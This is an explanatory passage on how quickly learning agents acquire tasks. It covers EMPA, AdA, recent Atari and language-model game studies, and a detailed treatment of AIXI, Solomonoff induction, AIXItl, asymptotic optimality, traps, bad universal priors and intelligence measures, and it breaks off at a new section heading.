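EMPA's exploration and planning were both necessary. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves, EMPA failed badly at games that require several steps in the right order before any reward appears. Removing parts of the planner caused similar failures.

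The comparison favors EMPA in two ways. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It was also limited to games that can be written in VGDL, the Video Game Description Language, as all 90 games were. EMPA therefore shows how much time the right prior knowledge can save, but not where a system could get such knowledge for tasks that its designers haven't analyzed. EMPA also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, so one touch is enough to learn a rule, whereas the courier's routes need hundreds of days because the same choice gives different results.

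### Learning to learn

Developers can train a system on so many tasks that it learns how to explore new ones, instead of building in the right assumptions. According to Lake and colleagues, early attempts to share a network's learning between Atari games brought only modest benefits. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), DeepMind's attempt at the idea on a far larger scale.

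AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand, where objects can combine or vanish according to rules that the player may not know. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at the start. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates the cube, while a wrong pair destroys ingredients that the player needs. Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. A mistake that makes the task impossible therefore wastes only the rest of that trial.

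DeepMind trained AdA on a pool of 25 billion such tasks, concentrating on those neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. Since AdA could do well only by using its early trials to improve its later ones, training gradually produced a network that explores, remembers and adjusts. After training, its parameters stayed fixed, so it learned about new tasks entirely in context. It improved with further trials on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. Thirteen trials of a task take less than nine minutes.

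To compare AdA with people, DeepMind had 100 players attempt 30 new tasks that its researchers had designed by hand. The players first did 23 practice tasks to get used to the controls and rules. Both AdA and the players improved over repeated trials, and AdA's typical score rose at least as steeply. AdA could not solve one task that people could, which required using one object to move another, probably because such situations were extremely rare in its training. It solved some tasks that people failed, most likely because they demanded very precise control. Some players reported a lag in the display, which may have lowered their scores.

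AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at its speed of 7.5 steps a second. After that training, it can learn a new task within a few minutes of first encountering it. But its prior knowledge came from the same world and the same kinds of rules as the test, so the result is evidence of human-speed learning in XLand and not much beyond it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

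Systems that learn each Atari game from scratch seem to have improved only modestly in recent years. *DyMoDreamer* reports a mean score of 1.57 and a median of 0.71 after two hours of play, both lower than EfficientZero's. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers (2025)* lists the record holder as EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor that also plans ahead.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, improved BBF by averaging the estimates of five networks. To save computation, they made two updates per action instead of eight. The average over the middle half of the scores rose from 0.84 for BBF under the same settings to 0.96, using about eight times as much computation. A single network of about the same total size scored 0.72, so the gain didn't come from size alone. BBF still scores higher, above 1, when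 it makes its full eight updates per action.

The largest recent gains in learning speed come from systems with much more prior knowledge. *Reason to Play (2026)* compared 32 people with eight large reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on twelve games written in VGDL. Large reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. The leading models learned as quickly as people and got as far in the games. Deep reinforcement learning systems needed orders of magnitude more experience and still played worse.

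This may be the best evidence so far that a general-purpose system can learn simple video games at a human pace, because nobody had to build in the rules of such games, whereas Tsividis and colleagues built them into EMPA. But VGDL dates from 2013 and the games come from an earlier brain-imaging study, so the models may well have read about similar games during pretraining. That makes this a weaker test of learning unfamiliar tasks than ARC-AGI-3.

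Pretraining doesn't always save this much. *Odysseus (2026)* used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model that takes in images and text. The model was only about twice as sample-efficient as a smaller network that learned the same game from scratch. This may be because reinforcement learning still changes the parameters through many small updates, even if the model already knows what a ladder or an enemy is. A model that can work out a rule from one observation and act on it immediately avoids most of that practice. The two studies used different games and measures, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

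A language model can also write down what it has learned as a computer program. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote Python programs that play Atari games and revised them based on the results. The programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning after far less play. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by a language model outscored PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on all six Atari games tested. PPO had only 100,000 actions in each game, far fewer than it normally needs, so BBF would have been a harder baseline to beat.

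Other programs describe the game instead of playing it. The system in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning (2025)* follows EMPA's approach, but a language model writes the theory of the game in Python, which can express many rules that VGDL can't. A planner then uses the theory to choose actions. It is hard to know when such a theory is good enough. The usual check is whether the program correctly predicts what happens in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses (2026)* found that a program can pass this check and still lead the planner to lose. A rare rule may matter only in situations that random play hardly ever reaches but a skilled opponent can reach on purpose.

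## What is AIXI, and which of its resources are unlimited?

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn in any environment a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name combines AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's beliefs about its environment. Like the game-learning system EMPA, AIXI keeps a probability for every possible set of rules, but EMPA considers only games that can be written in VGDL, while AIXI considers every environment that can be written as a program. Nobody can build AIXI, because choosing a single action would take unlimited computation. Its definition assumes unlimited computation but not unlimited experience.

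### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number, and it can be zero in nearly every cycle. In chess, it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles.

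AIXI doesn't know in advance how the environment will respond to every action, so planning alone is not enough. It also needs a set of hypotheses about the environment, a way to weigh them, and a way to change the weights as it learns.

### Every program is a hypothesis

Each hypothesis is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. One program might simulate a chess opponent, another a city's traffic, and another a world in which nothing ever happens. AIXI considers all such programs. Before it has any experience, AIXI gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits reduce it to 1/1,024. This weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

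The weights come from Ray Solomonoff, who used them in 1964 to predict sequences of symbols. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence *x* is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. A million ones in a row have a fairly high prior, because a short program can print them. A particular record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a very low one, because hardly any such record has a program much shorter than itself. The prior combines two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Ockham preferred the simpler ones.

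AIXI learns by permanently discarding every program that would have printed anything different from what AIXI has seen. The remaining programs keep their old weights, so each has a larger share of the total. This also works in environments that involve chance. A button that gives a reward half the time corresponds to a large collection of programs, each with its own fixed list of results, and AIXI discards most of them as it sees the results.

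### Two buttons and three programs

In an invented example, a machine has two buttons, and AIXI can press one in each cycle. The left button always pays one coin. Only three programs are possible, and they differ in what the right button does. The real AIXI would consider infinitely many programs, most of them far longer than these.

| What the right button does | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after one press that pays nothing |
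|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 57% | 80% |
| B: pays 3 coins every time | 4 bits | 1/16 | 29% | discarded |
| C: pays nothing the first time and 3 coins every time after | 5 bits | 1/32 | 14% | 20% |

If AIXI had only one press, it would choose the left button, since the right one pays 3 × 2/7 = 0.86 coins on average. With ten presses, it starts with the right button, because it can use what it learns from that press in the other nine. If the first press pays nothing, that contradicts B, so AIXI discards B. A and C both predicted the result, and their weights of 1/8 and 1/32 now give them shares of 80% and 20%.

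Nine presses remain. If AIXI presses the right button again and C is true, it can collect 27 coins. If A is true, it gets nothing for this press and then eight coins from the left button. The average is 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 8 = 11.8 coins. Pressing left every time would earn only nine, so AIXI tries the right button a second time. If that also pays nothing, it discards C and presses left from then on.

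With a lifetime of two presses, AIXI would still try the right button once, but it would give up after one failure. It needs no separate rule for how much to explore, because the expected total already includes the value of exploring. If A is true, though, exploring leaves AIXI with eight coins after ten presses, while an agent that already knew this would have ten.

### The formula

Hutter's definition fits on one line:

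aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The parentheses after each max and Σ contain what that operator ranges over. The last sum includes only programs *q* for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula reads as follows from left to right.

| Symbols | Reading |
|---|---|
| aₖ = arg max(aₖ) | The action in cycle *k* is the one that makes everything to the right as large as possible, |
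| Σ(oₖrₖ) | adding up over every observation and reward that might follow it, |
| … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) | and doing the same for each later cycle up to the last one, *m*. |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | For each possible future, take the total reward from now to the end |
| Σ(q) | and multiply it by the combined weight of all the programs |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | that print exactly this history when a universal computer U runs them with these actions as input, |
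| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | where a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2 to the minus ℓ. |

The history in the sixth row starts at cycle 1, so the formula discards programs that conflict with anything that has already happened. The max and Σ signs alternate because AIXI will see the result of each action before it chooses the next, just as it saw the reward from the first press before deciding on the second.

### Computation without limit

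The last sum makes AIXI uncomputable. It runs over infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of these. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there is a procedure whose guesses eventually settle on AIXI's action. But they settle extremely slowly, and nobody can ever be sure that they have settled.

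Planning would take a lot of computation even if only one program were left. With two possible actions and two possible results per cycle, there are four ways each cycle can go. That makes about a million possible futures over ten cycles and about 10⁶⁰ over 100, and AIXI plans to the end of its life. It also remembers its whole history, so its memory is unlimited too. AIXI can take as long as it needs to compute each action, because the environment waits until it acts.

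Hutter calls the separation of data efficiency from computation time one of the key insights behind the theory, and illustrates it with code-breaking. Suppose AIXI receives a message encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Given the public key, a very short program can decrypt the message by searching for the factors. The program would take an extremely long time to run, but AIXI needs very little experience to find it because it is so short. This doesn't help with the four-dial lock described earlier, because nothing AIXI has seen determines the code.

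### Experience with a limit

Hutter suggests that the kind of agent he has in mind would live for about 2³² (4.3 billion) cycles. At one cycle per second, that is 136 years, a long human life. There would be roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and perception, so the agent could never try every action or wait for the same situation to recur.

AIXI is also scored from its first cycle, so it has no practice period. Its only prior knowledge is the preference for short programs. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops permanently. The robot has too little time to learn to recharge itself, so it needs some built-in abilities or a protected childhood. Someone could also supply knowledge at the start, for example by putting an encyclopedia into the first few observations, but AIXI would receive it as experience, after its lifetime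 had begun.

Hutter considers making later rewards count for less when the agent's lifetime is unknown. If the agent has a 99% chance of surviving each cycle, a reward 100 cycles away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the same reward now. Another possibility is to let the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Hutter notes that a person aged *k* rarely plans for more than the next *k* years.

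An infinite lifetime without such discounting can ruin the agent's behavior. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for *n* days in a row can then take *n*² days of holiday, with a reward of 1 for each day off. If it lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for ten days and rest for 100. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If it lives forever, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. This happens even if the agent knows the rule from the start, so the failure doesn't come from having to learn it.

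AIXI therefore doesn't strictly assume unlimited learning time, although its definition sets no deadline for any particular task. The strongest guarantees about AIXI and its variants do hold only in the limit of unending experience, and even those need conditions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results showing that AIXI may never behave optimally if someone chooses a bad universal prior. So *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) overstates the guarantee when it says that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment that its prior doesn't rule out.

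But the description gets AIXI's goal wrong. An agent that did badly for a billion cycles and perfectly afterwards might satisfy a guarantee about the limit, but it would earn very little total reward over a finite lifetime. Hutter called an agent "universally optimal" if no program could learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction. He expected AIXI to meet this standard but did not prove it. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it, AIXI does maximize expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. This follows almost directly from the definition. A specialized agent could still learn much faster in the environment it suits.

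### A version with limited computation

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each one at most *t* units of computing time per cycle. These programs are possible agents, whereas AIXI's programs are possible environments. AIXItl works in three steps:

1. Before its first action, it checks every possible mathematical proof up to a chosen length. It keeps a program only if one of these proofs shows that the program never overstates the reward it can expect.
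2. In each cycle, it runs all the programs it has kept. Each proposes an action and claims a certain expected reward.
3. It takes the action with the highest claim.

Without the proofs, a program could win every vote by claiming an enormous reward. Judged by these claims, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits whose claims have a short enough proof. It excludes programs that act well but lack such a proof.

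AIXItl's computation per cycle is on the order of t·2ˡ. If it runs the programs one after another, for one millisecond each, the times per cycle are roughly as follows.

| Longest program allowed | Number of programs | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

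A hundred bits are enough for about 12 characters of ordinary text. Adding one bit to the permitted length doubles the total time, as does doubling the time for each program. Checking the proofs takes even longer, on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps for proofs of *n* bits, and the proofs usually have to be much longer than the programs they are about. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 400 million years to check proofs of 100 bits. None of this computation uses up experience, because the environment waits for each action.

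### Recent approximations

Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid this exhaustive search. One earlier approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play simple games such as Pac-Man. Self-AIXI, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* builds on, learns to predict its own future actions, so it doesn't have to search every possible sequence of them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which predicts the total future reward of each action directly, as Q-learning does, instead of modelling the environment. It is the first agent of this kind proven to come close to optimal behavior in the limit. *From AGI to ASI* still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

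Another approach is to train a neural network, which does most of the computation in advance. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this for Solomonoff's half of AIXI, which predicts but doesn't act. They generated random programs, ran them with limits on program length, running time and output, and trained networks to predict each next symbol. With enough data and a large enough network, the trained network should predict as if it were weighing all the programs. Its parameters then stay fixed, and it learns about each new sequence in context. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but choosing them less uniformly made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that the prior can still be universal when programs are chosen this way.

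Larger networks did better. Researchers can compute the best possible predictions for a simpler family of sequences, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones. The largest networks matched those predictions on average over 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. This is good evidence that training can produce near-ideal learning within one family, although the networks had trained on that family. Large networks trained on the output of random programs also transferred what they had learned to other prediction tasks. But nobody can compute the predictions of the full Solomonoff prior, so no experiment can directly measure how close the networks' predictions come to them.

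Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much a small gap from the ideal predictor could matter. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra prediction error is at most of the same order as the gap. In a single environment it can be far larger, growing as 2 to the power of the length of the environment's shortest program. Suppose the ideal predictor gives the opening of some sequence a probability of one in a million. If a trained network guessed at random for the 10,000 steps after that opening, its average training loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits, too little to notice on a test of average performance. Yet in the environment that always produces this opening, the network would learn nothing for those 10,000 steps.

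Li and Teng also show that the damage is limited if no environment is much more common in use than it was in training. If none is more than 100 times as common, the gap can add at most about 100 times as much error as it does on average. This supports adding artificial training data for rare but important tasks.

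## How long would AIXI take to learn a task?

AIXI has no single learning time, even if we ignore computation and count only cycles of experience. When the task is only to predict, the ideal learner makes at most about as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program that generates the data. When a task requires action, the number of failures can double with each extra bit in the program, and in some environments AIXI never learns the task.

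### Learning to predict

Suppose Solomonoff's predictor, the half of AIXI that doesn't act, watches a source of zeros and ones, such as a record of dry and rainy days. At step *t*, let μₜ be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, and ξₜ the predictor's estimate. Solomonoff's bound, as Hutter presents it, is

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The sum runs over every step, even if the sequence never ends, and E is the average over the sequences the source might produce. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The bound holds up to a constant that depends on the universal computer chosen.

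If K is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the total squared error is at most 347. An estimate that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the predictor can be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 steps on average, however long it runs.

The reason is easiest to see for a sequence that involves no chance:

1. The predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), because its sum includes the shortest program that prints the sequence, and that program has a weight of 2^(−K).
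2. The same probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each symbol just before seeing it.
3. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next symbol a probability of 50% or less, the product falls by at least half. It starts at 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K), so this happens at most K times.

With K = 1,000, the predictor bets on the wrong symbol at most 1,000 times. The bound on squared error comes from the same product, because (1 − *a*)² never exceeds −½ ln *a* for any probability *a*.

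If the source does involve chance, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will often be wrong. Let L be the number of mistakes that this informed forecaster expects to make. Then Solomonoff's predictor expects to make at most

2k + 2√(k · L)

more, where k = K · ln 2. Suppose again that K is 1,000 and that the informed forecaster is wrong 100,000 times in a million. Solomonoff's predictor would be wrong at most about 18,000 more times, which is 1.8% of its predictions. Over 100 million predictions with the same error rate, the difference would be less than 0.2%.

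These bounds limit how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. A short program can print 10¹⁰⁰ zeros and then switch to ones. The ideal predictor would be almost certain of another zero at that point, so it would mispredict the switch. Even for the ideal predictor, then, a small number of mistakes doesn't guarantee a short learning time.

### Why acting can take exponentially longer

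A predictor learns the right answer after every mistake, but an agent that receives only rewards may learn just that its action was wrong.

Hutter illustrates the difference with an example he calls OnlyOne. An agent can choose from many actions, one of which always earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. Hutter considers only cases where the rewarded action has no description much shorter than itself, since an agent that prefers short programs would find a simple action early. There are roughly 2^K such actions, where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. Whatever order the agent tries them in, one comes last, and in the environment that rewards that action, the agent fails about 2^K times. The search for the four-dial lock's code works the same way.

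| Shortest program (K) | Most wrong predictions | Most failed actions, roughly | Time at one action per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 20 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 40 | 1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹³ years |

The figures leave out constant factors. Once K is much above 32 bits, learning OnlyOne could take longer than the 2³² cycles Hutter has in mind for an agent's lifetime. No other agent can do better across all these environments, so Hutter reasonably concludes that the example doesn't count against AIXI in particular.

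A task that involves action doesn't necessarily require 2^K failures. Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and its only feedback is a reward for each correct prediction. Because there are only two possible answers, AIXI can also infer the right one from a missing reward. For a simple version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, Hutter could prove only that the number of mistakes is at most of the order of 2^K. In his proof, each mistake is guaranteed to eliminate only one of the programs that could cause AIXI to predict wrongly, whereas a mistake by Solomonoff's predictor eliminates half of the remaining weight. But he suspected that the true limit was proportional to K, and he couldn't construct a sequence that required more mistakes than that.

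Information from elsewhere can also shrink the exponential, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for the environment *given everything the agent has already observed*. If the right action takes 1,000 bits to describe and AIXI has read a manual that specifies 995 of them, it has only 2⁵ = 32 actions left to try. The manual can be in any form that AIXI can decode. Hutter uses this to argue that even a bound as weak as 2^K can become useful after a period of instruction.

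### Being optimal in the limit

No useful bound for acting agents can depend on K alone, so researchers have also studied a weaker guarantee, that an agent eventually does as well as possible. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of it. Let V* be the highest expected future reward possible from the agent's current position, with later rewards discounted, and let V be the expected future reward from the agent's own way of acting, discounted the same way.

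- An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if V* − V approaches zero in every environment of the class.
- It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all cycles so far approaches zero.

Suppose an agent takes a bad action in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise acts perfectly. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million cycles and never stops making them, but they become so rare that the average gap tends to zero. Under ordinary discounting, the agent is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. Neither definition limits how long an agent can take to improve.

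Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly optimal in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring, even though better rewards are available.

The earlier two-button machine shows how that can happen. The left button still pays one coin, but AIXI now considers only two programs: a 3-bit program in which the right button never pays, and an 8-bit program in which it always pays three coins. Their shares are 97% and 3%. Coins count 0.9 times as much with each cycle, so pressing left forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 coins. Trying the right button once, then pressing whichever button pays more, is worth 30 coins if the right button works and 9 if it doesn't. The average is 0.03 × 30 + 0.97 × 9 = 9.6 coins, so AIXI presses left.

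AIXI faces the same choice in the next cycle, with the same shares, because pressing left reveals nothing about the right button. If the 8-bit program is the true one, AIXI could learn the task by pressing right once, but it never does, so it forever earns a third of what it could. A more patient AIXI, with a discount of 0.99, would try the right button, but not if the second program were 11 bits long instead of 8.

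Although the result is bad, it is hard to say what AIXI did wrong. It weighed the experiment's downside against the expected benefit, and the experiment wasn't worth it. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) describes this kind of behavior as suboptimal in one sense but still the most rational available. People behave similarly when they leave most of the dishes on a menu untried. But AIXI can't be used to support the claim that a general system eventually learns every task, because it tries to earn reward, not to learn every task, and it learns when learning seems likely to help.

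### Can any other agent do better?

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether a different agent could be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments without chance. They proved four results:

| Type of optimality | Condition | Does such an agent exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Any computable way of discounting | No |
| Weak | The agent itself is computable | No |
| Weak | The agent looks further ahead as it ages, with discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | No |
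| Weak | The discount is the same in every cycle | Yes, but it is uncomputable |

The proof for strong optimality uses two environments. In the first, going up earns ½ and going down earns 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves. The second environment is the same until the agent has stopped making these runs. From then on, a long enough run of downward moves earns a reward of 1 in every later cycle. With a discount of 0.99, the run would have to last 29 cycles. The agent never makes this run, so the two environments look identical to it, and it keeps earning ½.

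For a computable agent, the proof is simpler. An environment can run a copy of the agent's program to predict its next action, then reward only the opposite action. The agent then receives no reward, while an agent that did the opposite would receive the maximum. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very worrying, because such an environment has to be about as complex as the agent and designed against it. But they acknowledge that an environment containing other learning agents might come closer to being like this.

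With discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the future's value at age *t* lies beyond age 2*t*. To rule out a better way of acting, the agent would need to explore for periods about as long as its whole life so far. Doing so repeatedly would give up too much reward even for weak optimality, but if the agent stops exploring, it can miss a better way of acting. The horizon that Hutter suggested grows with the agent's age in much the same way.

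If the discount stays the same, the agent can succeed by exploring less and less often, but for longer each time. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts as if the first environment on its list that fits the evidence were the true one. In cycle *t*, it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/*t*, and the burst lasts for about log *t* cycles. Over its first million cycles, it would spend about 100 exploring. That is enough to find everything that matters eventually, but it could take an extremely long time.

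Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, got around the first impossibility result, which applies only to agents that don't use chance. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* in cycle *t* explores less and less often but never stops entirely. Their agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, as long as it doesn't plan further ahead as it ages.

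Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, and each expedition is the course of action that it expects to teach it the most. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step. If its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less as it runs out of things to find out. For an expedition of *m* steps, the probability of taking each step is at most

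1 / (m² · (m + 1)).

Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. For a ten-step expedition, the chance that it deliberately follows the plan is at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance that it deliberately follows the whole plan is at most 1/1,100¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Other expeditions may happen to recommend the same actions, which would raise the chance of completing the plan. Still, Inq's guarantee allows a learning time far longer than the age of the universe.

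A simpler remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. It sometimes picks unlikely environments, so it would sooner or later press the right-hand button. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent is weakly optimal, but according to Cohen and colleagues, it is not strongly optimal.

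### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do *from its current position*, so they are much less reassuring in environments with traps.

Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, action 1 leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1, and action 0 leads to hell, where it is always 0. In the other, the actions are reversed. If an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, more intelligence or a longer life would not help, because it has nothing to base its choice on and gets no second attempt in which to use what it learns.

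An agent in hell still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no other agent could earn any reward from there either. Lattimore and Hutter call this an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Hutter suggests counting the wrong first action as a single mistake, which removes the problem by definition. That is a fair way to judge the agent, but it doesn't help anyone who depends on it.

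Exploration makes matters worse, because even a small risk per action adds up, as it did for the courier. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated eventually, under an assumption about how dangerous its environment is. The agent has to try a dangerous action at some point to rule out the possibility that it is the best one.

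People usually rely on inherited fears and warnings from others, rather than trial and error, to learn about cliffs and poisons. So for tasks with traps, it only makes sense to demand that a system eventually learn everything if someone also specifies what the system knows at the start or who will teach it.

### Priors that prevent learning

AIXI's starting weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the universal computer that runs the programs, much as the length of a text depends on its language. The choice of computer matters little for prediction. If a 500-bit program can translate between two computers' languages, switching from one to the other adds at most 500 bits to K, and therefore at most about 500 mistakes.

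Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable way of acting, however foolish, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts in this way, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. It still puts some weight on every other environment.

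Suppose the foolish rule is to do nothing, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the punishing environment has 91% of the weight. If AIXI breaks the rule, it expects at most 0.09, even if it is sure of a perfect future in all the other environments, so it will obey if it expects 0.2 from doing nothing. While AIXI obeys, the punishing environment makes exactly the same predictions as the normal mixture, so its weight stays at 91% however much AIXI observes. AIXI will break the rule only if the reward it expects from obeying falls to 0.09 or less.

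It follows that for any finite lifetime and any way of acting, some universal prior makes that way of acting the only optimal one for AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to a wider range of mixtures. Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", which makes all actions seem equally good for a whole lifetime of *m* cycles. This prior is based on a computer that scrambles the agent's actions and has no programs shorter than *m* bits. They admit that this computer is unnatural, and a different lifetime would need a different one.

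Probably nobody would choose such a prior, and AIXI with an ordinary programming language as its reference might do well in most environments that people care about. But this can't yet be turned into a theorem, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer. Without a condition on the prior, AIXI's learning time has no finite limit, even for simple tasks. Leike and Hutter point out that these include choosing between a few slot machines, a problem that much simpler algorithms solve.

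AIXI is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter prove that every way of acting, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI would help more, but it would also bring back the danger of traps.

### Bounds with a finite number of steps

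A finite limit on learning time is possible if the agent considers only finitely many environments. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm for an agent that knows the true environment is one of N models, which can be of any kind. With high probability, the agent acts nearly optimally in all but about

N · log² N

cycles, up to a constant factor. They also give a matching lower bound, so no cleverer algorithm could do much better in general.

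Before the constant factor, the formula gives about 100,000 cycles for 1,024 models and about 400 million for a million models. There are about 2^K programs of K bits, so if the models are all the programs up to that length, the number of cycles again grows roughly as 2^K. OnlyOne was therefore not an isolated case. A learner that assumes nothing beyond a limit on program length will take exponentially long on some tasks.

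An infinite set of environments has a common limit only under further conditions. Lattimore and colleagues identify the key condition as compactness, which means, roughly, that a finite number of the environments closely approximate all the others. AIXI's full set of environments has no common limit because, for any proposed number of cycles, it contains a task of guessing an even longer string of random digits.

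### Putting speed into a measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula in 2007. In the form that Leike and Hutter use, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, and V is the discounted reward that the agent expects to earn in ν from the first cycle on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, provided that its prior uses the same weights. With a different universal computer, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

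The formula effectively has a deadline that the informal definition lacks, because the discount determines how much the early cycles count. For example, an agent might earn nothing for 1,000 cycles while it learns and earn the maximum from then on.

| Discount per cycle | Share of the score that depends on the first 100 cycles | Score of the slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63% | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 10% | 0.37 |
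| 0.9999 | 1% | 0.90 |

The same agent scores very poorly in the top row and very well in the bottom one. The theory doesn't determine which discount is right, so anyone using the measure has to decide how heavily to discount later rewards. If the discount is steep, much of the score comes from cycles before any agent has had a chance to learn, so it depends on how well the agent's prior happens to suit the environment. The measure also ignores computation, so an agent that takes a century to choose each action scores as well as one that makes the same choices in a second.

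In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that takes real time into account. The examinee, which could be a person, animal or machine, faces a series of interactive environments and has a limited time in each. The environments become more complex after successes and simpler after failures. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called it an "anytime" test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. They balanced the rewards so that random behavior would score zero on average, and excluded environments in which an early mistake makes all later actions pointless. The exclusion makes scores easier to interpret, but the test can't measure how well an examinee avoids such mistakes.

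### A working approximation

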